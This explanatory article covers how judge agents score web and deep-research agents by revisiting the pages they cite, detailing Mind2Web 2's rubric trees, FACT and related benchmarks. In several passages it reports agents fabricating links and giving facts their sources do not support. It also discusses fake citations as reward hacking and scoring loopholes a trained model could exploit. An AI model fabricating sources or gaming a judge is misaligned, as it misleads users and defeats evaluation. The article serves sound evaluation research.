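# Checking a web agent's answers by revisiting the pages it cites

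## What it means to check an answer against its sources

A web agent is a program in which a large language model searches and browses the web to carry out a user's request. Deep research systems, offered by OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others, are web agents that may read for many minutes and then write a long report with links to their sources. Developers and researchers can score such answers by having a second program open each link, read the page and decide whether it supports the statement next to the link. This second program is a judge agent, which uses language models and tools, here including page fetching, to score another system's answer. A claim is one statement in the answer that the judge can check separately, and the cited page is the web page or PDF at the link given as the claim's source.

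Suppose a user asks for a wardrobe under $300, and the agent names a model, gives its price as $249 and links to a shop's product page. An answer like this can go wrong in at least four ways. The agent may have invented a link that looks like one of the shop's but never led to a page. The link may open a real page about something else, such as the shop's delivery terms. It may open the right product page, but the price there is $299. Or the agent may give no link at all, leaving no page to check.

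Human annotators found all four failures in agents' answers for *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 laborious search tasks. One agent had to supply an Amazon purchase link and made one up without visiting Amazon. In another task, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser directly, found the correct page but reported an address that differed from the actual one by a few words.

### Four questions about one link

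Behind the wardrobe example lie four separate questions:

1. Does the page exist?
2. Can the judge read it?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?

They need different evidence, and evaluators often run them together.

A cited link that fails to open may be dead, meaning it once led to a page, or fabricated, meaning it never did. Both produce the same error in a browser. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, told them apart by looking up each failing link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive held no copy from any date, they counted the link as fabricated. They classified 3–13% of cited links this way, depending on the system. The archive does not hold every page that ever existed, so a missing copy is good evidence of fabrication but not proof.

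A page can also exist but be unreadable to the judge, because it sits behind a paywall or a bot check, or loads its text only after scripts have run. The server's status code is a poor guide to whether the text is there. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program and found that 20.9% of those returned with status 200, the code for success, lacked the page's main content. The accurate verdict on an unreadable page is "unverifiable", since the judge cannot tell whether the page supports the claim. Many judges do not have this option. *Mind2Web 2*, for example, instructs its judge to treat an inaccessible page as one that does not support the claim. This strictness has some justification, because a user who cannot open the link cannot check it either, but it penalizes the agent for what may be the judge's own failure to access the page.

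A cited page supports a claim if it states or plainly implies it. This is a much narrower test than whether the page is on the right topic. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining them as infinite sums. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 language models on both relevance and support. Among the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39–77% of cases. A checker that tested only whether links worked and pages were on topic would have missed most of the problems.

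Whether a cited page supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the shop's page shows an old price, the claim "$249" is fully supported but false. The price could also be correct while the link goes to the delivery terms, which leaves a true claim without support. A judge that reads only the cited page can determine whether it supports the claim, but can learn little about whether the claim is true. *Mind2Web 2* explicitly assumes that cited pages are credible and leaves the credibility of sources out of scope.

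### Why there is no answer key

Many benchmarks compare answers with a list of correct ones, which is simpler than checking sources. This works for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that are hard to research but have short, fixed answers. Few people ask such questions, though. The request for a wardrobe under $300 has many acceptable answers, and the set changes whenever a shop changes a price or sells out. Marking against a list written in March could reject a good answer in June. *Mind2Web 2* reports that 57 of its 130 tasks depend explicitly on dates or on information that changes in this way.

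The list of requirements stays the same whatever the agent finds. The item must be a wardrobe, it must cost less than $300, and a page must show both. Checking an answer against this list takes far less work than finding one, a gap that the benchmark's designers call the generation-verification asymmetry. When they had people attempt 30 of the tasks by hand, people spent 18 minutes and opened about 110 web pages per task on average. A checker can open only the pages that the answer cites.

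Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. If a user asks for the cheapest wardrobe in a shop and the agent names one, no product page can show that it is the cheapest, so a judge would have to repeat the search to confirm the answer. The task designers therefore avoided words like "cheapest" and "list all" unless a fixed source or a known answer could settle the question. This choice of questions is part of why the answers are easy to check.

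### From human raters to judges that fetch pages

By 2020, researchers were asking people whether machine-written summaries were faithful to their source texts, but methods and terms varied between studies. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common standard by defining when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* offered as its source if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must be understandable on its own once the time is known.

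The framework's running example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968. It does not state his age, but anyone can work it out from the dates, so the statement passes. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone specifies who "he" is and what date is meant. Web answers need the same step, because a claim taken out of a report often loses its subject or its date. The words "according to" in the definition mean that a statement is tested against its source and not for truth, which the framework leaves to separate measures of source quality.

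Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the test to four commercial search engines that write answers with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). They put 1,450 queries to each, and 34 human raters checked the answers against the cited pages. The study reported two measures that are still in use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer that attached many irrelevant citations to each statement, along with the relevant ones, could have high recall but would have low precision.

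On average, 51.5% of sentences had full support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences, or recall, was 11.1% for YouChat and between 58.7% and 68.7% for the other three. Liu and his co-authors noted that verifiability is not the same as factuality. A citation lets readers check a statement and draw their own conclusions.

Human rating was slow, at about four minutes for each answer with citations, and hard for others to repeat. In the same year, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated it using an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. φ(*p*, *s*) is 1 if the model finds that passage *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. A statement earns a recall score of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages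 joined together, *s*) = 1. A citation counts as irrelevant, and loses its precision score, if its passage does not entail *s* alone and the remaining cited passages still do.

The systems under test could cite only from a fixed collection of 100-word passages, cut from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from a filtered crawl of the web. This made the results repeatable, but two of the four questions could not come up, because every passage existed and the scorer could read all of them. The experiments also showed that a system could get an almost perfect citation score by copying out the top search result and citing it, which is why the benchmark measured fluency and correctness too.

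Checks of live pages soon followed. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that splits a medical answer into statements, downloads the linked pages and asks GPT-4 whether each page supports each statement. Whether the cited pages existed became a question again, because only 40–70% of the links from models without web access were valid. GPT-4 with web search did not have that problem, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that none of its sources supported. The pipeline was lenient in that a statement passed if any page cited in the answer supported it, even if the link was not next to that statement.

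Fetching pages also makes the judge an agent. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary language model judge as a function *y* = *J*(*x*, *C*), which takes an answer *x* and some supplied material *C* and returns a verdict *y*. It must guess anything missing from *C*. An agent judge takes actions such as opening a page, adds each result to what it has gathered, and gives its verdict when the checking ends. The sequence of actions may be fixed in advance or depend on what the judge finds. A program that opens every link in order and asks a model one question about each page therefore counts as an agent judge, though a simple one.

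Some judge agents may open only the links in the answer, while others may search the whole web. For the wardrobe, a judge confined to the product page sees $299 and rejects the claim of $249. A judge with free search might find another shop selling the wardrobe at $249 and accept the claim. The other shop's price is some evidence that the claim is true, but accepting it is a mistake if the judge is checking whether the cited page supports the claim, because a user who follows the link still finds $299.

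Free search is more useful where there is no link to follow. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge with live web search to decide whether the court opinions and scientific papers that language models cited existed. The judge could not distinguish a work it failed to find from one that did not exist, so when the quality of the lookups dropped partway through the study, it failed to confirm works that were real and its verdicts shifted towards fabrication.

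### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it fails. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it depends heavily on what share of the test claims are supported by their sources.

The test set of Leung and colleagues shows how badly this can mislead. It holds 624 claim-link pairs, many with planted errors, and the source supports the claim in only 18.4% of them. The table compares two of the language models the researchers tested as judges with an imaginary judge that rejects every claim. The two models' false rejection rates are the published ones. Their other figures were calculated from those rates and the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number.

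| Judge | Correct verdicts | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85% | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 2% | 47% |
| Rejects every claim | 82% | 0% | 100% |

The judge that never reads a page has an accuracy within three points of GPT-5.4-mini's. GPT-OSS-120B has the best accuracy of the three but rejects nearly half of the good citations. F1 does not help compare the two real models, since their scores are almost the same, 0.67 and 0.65.

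Which error matters more depends on the use. Someone checking a legal brief for fabricated sources will tolerate false rejections but wants few false acceptances. If a developer uses the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, both errors do harm, because false acceptances reward the model for bad citations and false rejections may teach it to cite less or to hedge. Naboulsi argues for reporting the direction of a judge's errors so that readers know which way to adjust the result. For instance, if a judge tends to fail to find works that exist, the measured fabrication rate is an upper bound.

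## How Mind2Web 2 builds a judge for each task

*Mind2Web 2* gives each of its 130 tasks its own judge agent, a Python script that scores answers to that task only. The script sets out the task's requirements as a rubric tree, a hierarchy whose lowest nodes are yes-or-no checks. It uses a language model to make most of the checks and combines the results with ordinary arithmetic. Each call to the model covers one narrow question, such as whether a certain product page shows a price of $249, rather than a whole answer.

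The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603. Researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon built them. *AgentSearchBench*, a workshop paper by Gou, Huang and colleagues, presents a smaller version of the benchmark with 100 tasks and the same kind of judge.

In one example task from Mind2Web 2, a user has $200 to $600 to spend at IKEA and wants five pieces of white furniture: a two-door wardrobe, a bed frame, a chair, a desk and a floor lamp. Another task asks for the latest winner of the Pritzker Prize for architecture, the winner's highest degree, and two of their buildings, each with its location, year of completion and a link to a page with photographs. Both requests are easy to understand but take a lot of looking up.

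The people who proposed the tasks based them on searches they needed to do themselves. Trained reviewers then helped them revise the wording, and a task entered the benchmark only after at least two more people had attempted it and confirmed that it worked. Each task had to take a person at least five minutes. Words such as "nice" and "effective" were not allowed, because no one can verify from a web page whether a restaurant is nice.

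### Turning an answer into claims

An agent's answer is free text with links. The researchers told every agent to search the web and give a link for each piece of information, so an answer without links breaks an explicit instruction. They worded the instruction more strongly for OpenAI's Operator and Google's Gemini Deep Research, which sometimes left sources out.

The script first passes the answer to the Extractor, a language model instructed to fill in a form. For the wardrobe, the form might have fields for the name, price, colour and link. The Extractor must copy only what the answer explicitly contains and leave the other fields empty. It may not create or infer a link, and it must ignore links that are obviously malformed. Without these rules, a model that recognized the wardrobe might fill in the correct link even though the agent hadn't given it, and the answer would wrongly pass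 the check.

Next, the script inserts the extracted details into sentences that its writers prepared, such as "This page shows that the wardrobe costs $249". The judge checks these sentences as claims. Each claim makes sense alone because the prepared sentence already names its subject.

However, the judge checks only facts that have a field in the form. Mind2Web 2 describes attribution as whether every statement in the answer is supported by its sources, but the scripts don't check every statement. If the rubric has no check on durability, an agent could add a paragraph about how long the wardrobe lasts, with an invented test result and an invented link, without affecting its score. Some systems write thousands of words in reply to these tasks, so most of the answer can go unchecked.

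### Checking a claim against a page

A second component, the Verifier, decides whether each claim holds. In the published experiments, the Extractor and the Verifier both ran on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

The Verifier judges some claims by logic and common sense, without a web page. For example, it checks whether a total of $334 lies between $200 and $600, or whether "Arthur" and "Arthur Zucker" name the same contributor. A few tasks also use outside services, such as Google Maps for the travel time between two addresses.

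For a claim with a link, the Verifier receives:

- the claim and the address of the page
- the text of the page, cut off if it is too long
- screenshots of the page
- the original task and the agent's complete answer
- any extra instructions from the script's writers

The model that checks each claim returns its reasoning and a verdict of supported or not supported. The screenshots help when the evidence is visual, such as when a shop shows only in a photograph that a wardrobe is white. The complete answer supplies context that the claim may lack, but because it is the agent's own account, it could also make the model more lenient.

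The Verifier may ignore differences in letter case and small spelling variations, but it must base its verdict mainly on explicit evidence in the page. It must also answer "not supported" when a page is irrelevant, invalid or inaccessible, so a fabricated link gets the same verdict as a link to a shop that blocks automated visitors. Before the evaluation, people open blocked pages by hand and save the correct content where they can, so fewer real pages are rejected for being inaccessible.

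When an answer gives several links for one claim, *Mind2Web 2* requires only one of the pages to support it. In one answer, an agent cited two pages for the year 2016. One page gave 2016 and the other 2017, and the claim passed. Gao and colleagues' automatic citation scores, by contrast, were lowered by irrelevant citations. Because *Mind2Web 2* doesn't lower the score for extra links, an agent could attach five to every claim and pass even if only one supported it, and a user who clicked on another would find no support.

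### How the tree turns verdicts into a score

Every lowest node, or leaf, scores 0 or 1. The script then works upwards, computing each parent's score from those of its children. A parent scores 0 if a child that the designers marked as critical fails, but it can still get partial credit if a non-critical child fails.

Let *K*(*v*) be the critical children of a node *v*, and *N*(*v*) its non-critical children. The score *s*(*v*) lies between 0 and 1 and follows three rules, applied in order:

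1. If any child in *K*(*v*) scores less than 1, then *s*(*v*) = 0.
2. Otherwise, if *N*(*v*) has at least one member, *s*(*v*) = (1/|*N*(*v*)|) × Σ *s*(*u*), where the sum runs over every child *u* in *N*(*v*).
3. Otherwise, *s*(*v*) = 1.

The designers call this "gate-then-average". Critical children act as a gate, and only the non-critical ones enter the average.

The wardrobe node has four critical children, which check that the item comes from IKEA, that the price is accurate, that the wardrobe is white and that it has two doors. It has no non-critical children, so it scores 1 if all four checks pass and 0 if any fails. A white two-door wardrobe from IKEA with a misquoted price therefore scores 0. The designers allow partial credit only where a partial result is useful to the user, and they judged that an item that meets only some of its criteria usually isn't.

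The top node, or root, has one critical child, which checks that the total price is between $200 and $600, and five non-critical children, one for each piece of furniture. Suppose the total is within budget, three items pass and two fail. The score is the average of the five furniture checks, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6. The budget check is not part of the average, but if the total goes over $600, the score is 0 even if all five items pass. Operator once replied to this kind of request with a list that cost $1,277.97.

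Counting the passed checks would give a much higher score. Suppose the wardrobe has its four checks, the other four items have three each and the budget has one, for a total of 17. If two items each fail one check, 15 of the 17 checks pass, or 88%, while the tree still gives 0.6. The 0.6 is more informative for someone furnishing a room, because two of the five items are not what they asked for.

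The benchmark reports two main figures. Partial completion is the average root score over all tasks. Success rate is the percentage of tasks with a root score of exactly 1. The table shows how four possible answers to the furniture request count towards each.

| Total price | Items that pass | Root score | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 5 of 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Within budget | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | No |
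| Within budget | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | No |
| Over budget | 5 of 5 | 0 | No |

If a system got these four scores on four tasks, its partial completion would be 0.5 and its success rate 25%. A list with three good items and a list that is over budget both count as failures in the success rate.

Neither figure measures how accurate a system's citations are, because a black wardrobe with a correct link and a white wardrobe with an invented link both score 0. The rubrics deliberately combine the two kinds of failure. Mind2Web 2 requires the link check to be critical wherever a fact can reasonably be expected to have a link, so that an agent cannot get partial credit for facts it has not sourced.

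This strictness also makes the judge's own mistakes matter more. If the judge cannot read the product page for the desk, an otherwise perfect answer drops from 1 to 0.8 and no longer counts as a success. If the Verifier wrongly failed just 1% of valid checks, independently each time, a perfect answer to the furniture request would pass all 17 checks only 84% of the time, although its average score would still be about 0.96. Such errors affect the success rate more than the average score, especially for tasks with hundreds of checks.

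Some requirements depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and then for its first author's email address, there is no point in checking the address when the paper is wrong. In such cases, the designers mark the parent node as sequential, so a failure at one step stops the checks on all later steps.

By default, the scripts also skip any check that a failed critical node has made irrelevant. This short-circuiting saves time and model calls, but it means that a normal run doesn't record a verdict on every citation. For example, once the wardrobe has failed for its colour, the script may never open the page to check its price. The researchers turned short-circuiting off when they compared the judge's verdicts with a person's, so that every leaf had a verdict.

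### A script for one task

One of the published scripts shows how these parts work together. Its task is about Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. It asks for the first commit (a recorded code change) that added support for LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text. The answer must give the commit's short ID, its date and all of its contributors. For each contributor, it must also link to their profile on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and give the real name shown there.

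Unlike the furniture request, this task has a fixed answer, and the script contains it: the ID 44b5506, the date 7 December 2023 and five names. The design rules allow stored answers only where necessary, and only for a minor part of the criteria across the benchmark.

The tree has 20 leaves, and 13 of them check the answer without opening a page. Seven of these use plain code to test whether the answer provides an item, and six compare an extracted ID or name with the stored answer. The other seven leaves send the Verifier to a cited page. One confirms that the page mentions the commit, one checks the date and five check the contributors' profiles.

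The root is sequential, so the script checks the contributors only if the commit is right. An answer with the wrong commit scores 0. The two parts carry equal weight, so an answer with the correct commit and three of the five contributors scores (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

Under the scoring formula, the script also gives a contributor's profile link more weight than a comment in the code implies. Each contributor has two critical checks, that the answer gives a name and that the name is on the list, and one non-critical check, that the link leads to the person's GitHub profile. The comment describes the link as "nice to have but not essential". But the link is the only non-critical child, so the average in the second rule has just one term, and the contributor's score equals the link's score. A correct name without a working profile link therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong name. That may be fair,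 because the task does ask for the links.

Other gaps make the script too lenient. It compares each name with the whole list without checking that the five names are different, so an answer that repeated one real contributor five times could pass. It also checks only the first five names, so an answer with five correct contributors followed by ten invented ones would get full marks.

These problems would make the final score wrong even if the Verifier's language model never misread a page and answered every question correctly. An estimate of the Verifier's accuracy therefore covers only some of the ways the judge can fail.

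### How the scripts are written

Writing scripts like this by hand for 130 tasks would have taken too long, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft them. They first built a shared toolkit with the Extractor, the Verifier and the scoring code. For each script, they then gave the model the task description, the principles for designing rubrics, instructions for the toolkit and examples of common mistakes.

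The drafts went through two kinds of automatic debugging. In one, the system ran the script on an answer from OpenAI Deep Research and returned any error messages to the model, which revised the code until it ran cleanly. Every verification step automatically returned "true" during these runs, so they could reveal crashes but not checks that tested for the wrong thing. To find those faulty checks, the model reviewed its own script over several rounds against a checklist covering logic, missing requirements and unusual cases. The researchers found both steps indispensable because first drafts often needed several revisions.

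Annotators then checked the scripts in two stages. First, they read each script and compared its rubric with the task. Rubric trees that mixed sequential and parallel requirements usually needed editing by hand. In the second stage, annotators ran the script on real answers, one from each of six randomly chosen agents, and checked the verdicts against the saved pages. They often had to adjust the instructions to the Extractor and the Verifier so that the script would accept reasonable answers in unexpected forms. To avoid tailoring a script to these answers, they corrected only serious errors and kept the remaining answers for later testing.

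The trial on real answers is probably the most valuable step, because it is hard to predict how agents will phrase and arrange their answers. But six answers can test only some of the paths through a large tree. If none of the six agents repeated a contributor's name, for example, the trial would not have shown that the LLaVA script accepts repeated names.

The tasks and scripts together took at least 1,000 hours of work, or nearly eight hours per task. That is reasonable for a benchmark, since a finished script can score any number of answers from any system, but it is far too much for a single question from a user. The approach still needs less expert writing than PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate AI research and for which experts wrote the rubric trees by hand.

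### Tasks the designers ruled out

Mind2Web 2 also makes the judge's work easier by restricting which tasks it includes. The most important restriction is that a single web page must be enough for each check. A task may require information from dozens of pages, but only if it breaks down into claims that can each be confirmed from one page. The Verifier cannot combine pages, so it could not check a claim that depends on a person's date of birth from one page and the date of an album from another.

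They excluded several other kinds of task:

- facts that change within a very short time, such as exchange rates and stock prices
- questions that require watching a video or using non-English websites
- information behind a login or a paywall
- information that appears on a page only after a click, a search within the site or further scrolling
- sources without a stable address, such as pages of search results
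- tasks that explicitly call for complex reasoning or calculation

Shop prices are allowed, because they usually stay the same long enough for someone to save the page and check it.

These choices make sense for a benchmark that has to give repeatable results, but they limit how far its results extend. Mind2Web 2 reports that people checked the judge's individual verdicts and found about 99% correct, on tasks selected in this way. The same Verifier would probably do worse on questions about share prices, German regulations or articles in subscription journals. The restrictions also apply only to the tasks, not to the sources agents choose, so an agent can still cite a page that hides the relevant text in a collapsed section.

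### The release of the test rubrics

At first, the researchers published scripts for only ten tasks, which were meant for developers to practise on. For the 120 tasks in the test set, they published only the descriptions, because they worried that models might pick up the rubrics from their training data and that developers might use the judges as a source of reward in training. Such training could teach a model to satisfy these particular scripts without making it better at research. The concern is real, since the LLaVA script contains both the correct answer and loopholes that a model could learn to exploit.

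Under the July 2025 instructions in OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web-2 Benchmark* (2025), developers sent in their agents' answers, and the research team ran the evaluation and paid for it.

On 23 October 2025 the team released the scripts for the whole *Mind2Web 2* test set to improve "accessibility and adoption", according to the code's documentation. The project page still calls the test set private, but its rubrics are no longer private. Anyone who agrees to the conditions and shares their contact details can download the dataset.

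Developers can now also run the full evaluation themselves and submit the results, and the documentation suggests reading the scripts to understand the scoring. This makes the benchmark much easier to use and lets outsiders check the rubrics for mistakes. It also makes later scores harder to interpret, because a developer who reads the scripts while improving an agent may unintentionally fit the agent to the rubrics. The scores in the original paper do not have this problem, since the researchers collected the answers behind them between April and June 2025.

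The tasks have changed too. According to the dataset's changelog for *Mind2Web 2*, the October release replaced fixed time periods in several tasks with relative ones. A task about the past two years, for example, stays current longer than one about 2023 and 2024, but its correct answers change over time. Two scores are strictly comparable only if they come from the same version of the tasks and scripts, so a published score should state its version. The documentation lists the scripts of 14 July 2025 as the default.

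The judge's basic design has stayed the same. The developer notes for *Mind2Web 2* still list o4-mini as the default model. Keeping an old model makes it less likely that a change in scores comes from a change in the judge. The notes describe the average over parallel nodes as weighted, but the formula in the paper gives every non-critical child the same weight. The version of *Mind2Web 2* published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, has the same 130 tasks as the first preprint from June 2025 but covers ten systems instead of nine.

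The team has promised to review the tasks regularly and replace any that stop working because websites have changed. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests judge agents, avoids much of this upkeep. Its designers reused tasks from *Mind2Web 2* but removed or rewrote those that depended on the date, and kept only tasks with many acceptable answers. Their annotators also wrote a separate rubric for each response instead of one for each task. Such a rubric can cover statements in the response that no one could have anticipated from the task alone, but someone has to write a new one for every response.

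## Judges that work on any answer without a hand-built rubric

A script written for one task cannot score the answer to another. To check the sources of any report on any subject, developers use a more general judge, which takes its list of things to check from the answer itself. Most such judges work in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and pair each claim with its link.
2. Remove duplicates.
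3. Fetch the page behind each link.
4. Ask a language model whether the page supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

For example, such a judge would check a cited sentence about how long the wardrobe lasts, whereas a *Mind2Web 2* script checks it only if its rubric covers durability.

### Counting supported links

FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) follows these five steps closely. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to score long reports on 100 research tasks. Specialists in 22 fields wrote the tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash splits the reports into claims and gives the verdicts. Jina Reader converts each page to text, so the judge cannot confirm a colour that appears only in a photograph.

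If several statements with the same link report exactly the same fact, FACT keeps one of them. It does not merge statements with different links, so a fact with five supporting sources can count five times. FACT then labels each remaining pair of statement and link "support" or "not support".

Let *n*(*t*) be the number of pairs in the report on task *t*, and *s*(*t*) the number that the judge accepts. FACT reports two measures:

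- Citation accuracy is the average of *s*(*t*)/*n*(*t*) over all tasks. A report with no citations scores 0.
- Effective citations is the sum of *s*(*t*) over all tasks, divided by the number of tasks.

Suppose an agent writes one report with two citations, both good, and another with 100 citations, of which 50 are good. Its citation accuracy is 75%, because both reports carry equal weight, although only 52 of its 102 citations are good. Its effective citations score is 26, the average number of good citations per report.

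The two measures can rank systems very differently, as these results from April and May 2025 show.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Gemini's reports contained eleven times as many supported pairs as Claude's, but also roughly 25 unsupported pairs each, compared with fewer than one in Claude's. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants a broad survey or a short answer that needs little checking. Neither measure shows whether the supported facts matter to the question.

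FACT is still in use. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), from October, scores long reports with both measures.

### Claims without a link

FACT does not check claims without links, so an agent could raise its citation accuracy by removing the links from its doubtful claims. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this gap visible with two scores. "Citation faithfulness" divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims with a link, and "claim groundedness" divides it by the number of all claims.

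On one set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 63.6% for faithfulness but only 28.8% for groundedness. DR Tulu, an open system, scored about the same for faithfulness (64.7%) but higher for groundedness (46.3%). The two systems would seem equally well sourced if judged by faithfulness alone.

Groundedness has the opposite fault, because it counts every claim without a link as ungrounded, including common knowledge and claims that rely on a source the report cited a sentence earlier. Two other benchmarks treat such claims with more nuance.

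*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to write literature surveys on the subjects of published survey papers. When a statement has a link, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, finds the most relevant passage on the cited page and compares the statement with it. The judge keeps the passage, so a person can review the verdict without reading the whole page.

*ReportBench* checks statements without a link by first removing common knowledge and anything the report's references already support. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then search the web, and each model judges every remaining statement three times. The majority of the six votes decides the verdict, and the share of votes serves as a measure of confidence.

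OpenAI Deep Research averaged 88.2 statements with links and 38.9 without, so a judge like FACT would have skipped about three in ten. The cited pages supported 78.9% of the statements with links, while the web check accepted 95.8% of those without. The first figure measures support and the second estimates truth, so the difference does not show that the system is more reliable when it cites nothing. The six votes also come from two models of the same family, which may make the same mistakes.

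Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, instead try to recover the source that the report was relying on. Their judge sorts claims into six types:

| Type | Where the support is | Checked against a page? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A link in the same sentence | Yes |
| B | A source cited elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | A source cited in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | The report itself, which the claim summarizes | No |
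| E | No source needed, as with common knowledge | No |
| F | A source is needed, but the report gives none | No |

In one example, a report cites a linked source for its claim that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence, which has no link, attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductors. A later paragraph adds that higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. *DEER* traces the two later claims back to the first and checks them against its source.

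In symbols, let *C*(*s*) be the links in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) the earlier sentences on which a language model thinks *s* depends. The judge checks *s* against the pages in

*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*k*),

where the large union runs over every sentence *k* in *R*(*s*). If a sentence has no link of its own, *C*(*s*) is empty and all its candidate sources come from earlier sentences.

Only 62.5% of the claims of types A to C in the evaluated reports had their own link. With tracing, the judge could check about 91% of these claims. About 71% of the links that tracing recovered were correct. A simpler method, which collects every link within a fixed distance of the claim, found up to 93% of the correct links but also picked up many irrelevant ones.

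Han and colleagues consider the pipeline robust to tracing errors because a recovered link is only a candidate, and its page must still support the claim. This protects against false acceptance. But if the judge traces a claim to the wrong sentence, it opens the wrong page, finds no support and rejects a claim that may have a good source elsewhere in the report.

Type F is a larger gap. In the same example, the report claims, without a source, that the solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. *DEER* does not check this claim. The claim lowers the share of all claims that have a source to check, which is a separate measure, but does not affect the share of checked claims that pass. *ReportBench* would check it with the six-vote web check.

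### How splitting the answer changes the score

All these scores depend on how a language model divides the answer into claims in the first step. Suppose an answer says "The wardrobe costs $249, is white and has two doors" and links to a page that gives the price as $299 but confirms the other two details. The accuracy is 0% if the model treats the sentence as one claim and 67% if it splits it into three. Both choices are reasonable, but scores from judges that split sentences differently are not comparable.

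To test this step, annotators for *DEER* identified 728 claims by hand in two reports, or 7.2 per paragraph. GPT-5-mini, in the setting the designers chose, found only 5.2 per paragraph but covered 91% of the annotators' claims, which suggests that it often merged several claims into one. The larger GPT-5.2, working on fewer sentences at a time, covered 96% at about 16 times the cost.

A claim that the model misses is never checked, so it cannot fail. If the model tends to miss badly sourced claims, citation accuracy comes out too high. If it tends to miss well-sourced ones, both accuracy and effective citations come out too low. Sorting errors have similar effects in *DEER*. If the model mistakes a factual claim for a summary of the report, the claim goes unchecked. If it mistakes a summary for a factual claim, the judge may reject it for lack of a source.

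The model can also attach a link to the wrong sentence, especially when systems format their citations differently. Du and colleagues therefore reformatted the output of the ordinary language models with search tools, putting a numbered marker after each cited sentence and a list of sources at the end.

Even with the right claim and link, the judge may not see the relevant part of the page. To save money, Chen and colleagues have a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarize each page before the judge reads it. If the summary leaves out a price, the judge has no evidence for it, even though it appears clearly on the page.

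Like *Mind2Web 2*, FACT cannot combine evidence from different pages. If a claim needs two sources and cites both, the agent gets two failures even though the sources together support the claim.

### A rubric that the judge writes itself

A judge that starts from the answer cannot determine whether the answer meets the request. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) therefore has the judge write a rubric from the question first. The October 2026 study compares 16 language models on 100 search tasks, 46 of them adapted from *Mind2Web 2*. All 16 models use the same search tools and must give links for each item in their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the answers without being told which model wrote them.

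The rubric's three main parts are the number of items required (*N*), the conditions each item must meet, and a rule for dividing the answer into items. If a user asks for three two-door wardrobes under $300, *N* is 3, each wardrobe must have two doors and cost less than $300, and each product and its links form one "answer group".

The judge then fetches only the links in each group. It does not search for other sources or replace a missing link. It reads all the pages in a group together, so one page can confirm the price and another the number of doors. Each group receives one of three verdicts:

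- Correct: the judge could read at least one cited page, and the evidence supports every condition that applies.
- Unverifiable: the group has links, but all of them failed because of an access problem such as a timeout or a bot check, and the answer itself shows no other fault.
- Incorrect: any other case, including a missing or malformed link, an irrelevant page or a condition without support.

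The second verdict applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Suppose an agent cites two pages for a wardrobe, the product page and the shop's delivery terms. If the shop blocks the judge from the product page, the judge can read only the delivery terms. Those do not mention the price, so the verdict is "incorrect" even though the judge never saw the product page.

The rule can also be too lenient. Fabricated links are supposed to count as incorrect, but a site that blocks programs may return the same block notice for an invented address as for a real one. The judge could then mark the group unverifiable instead of incorrect.

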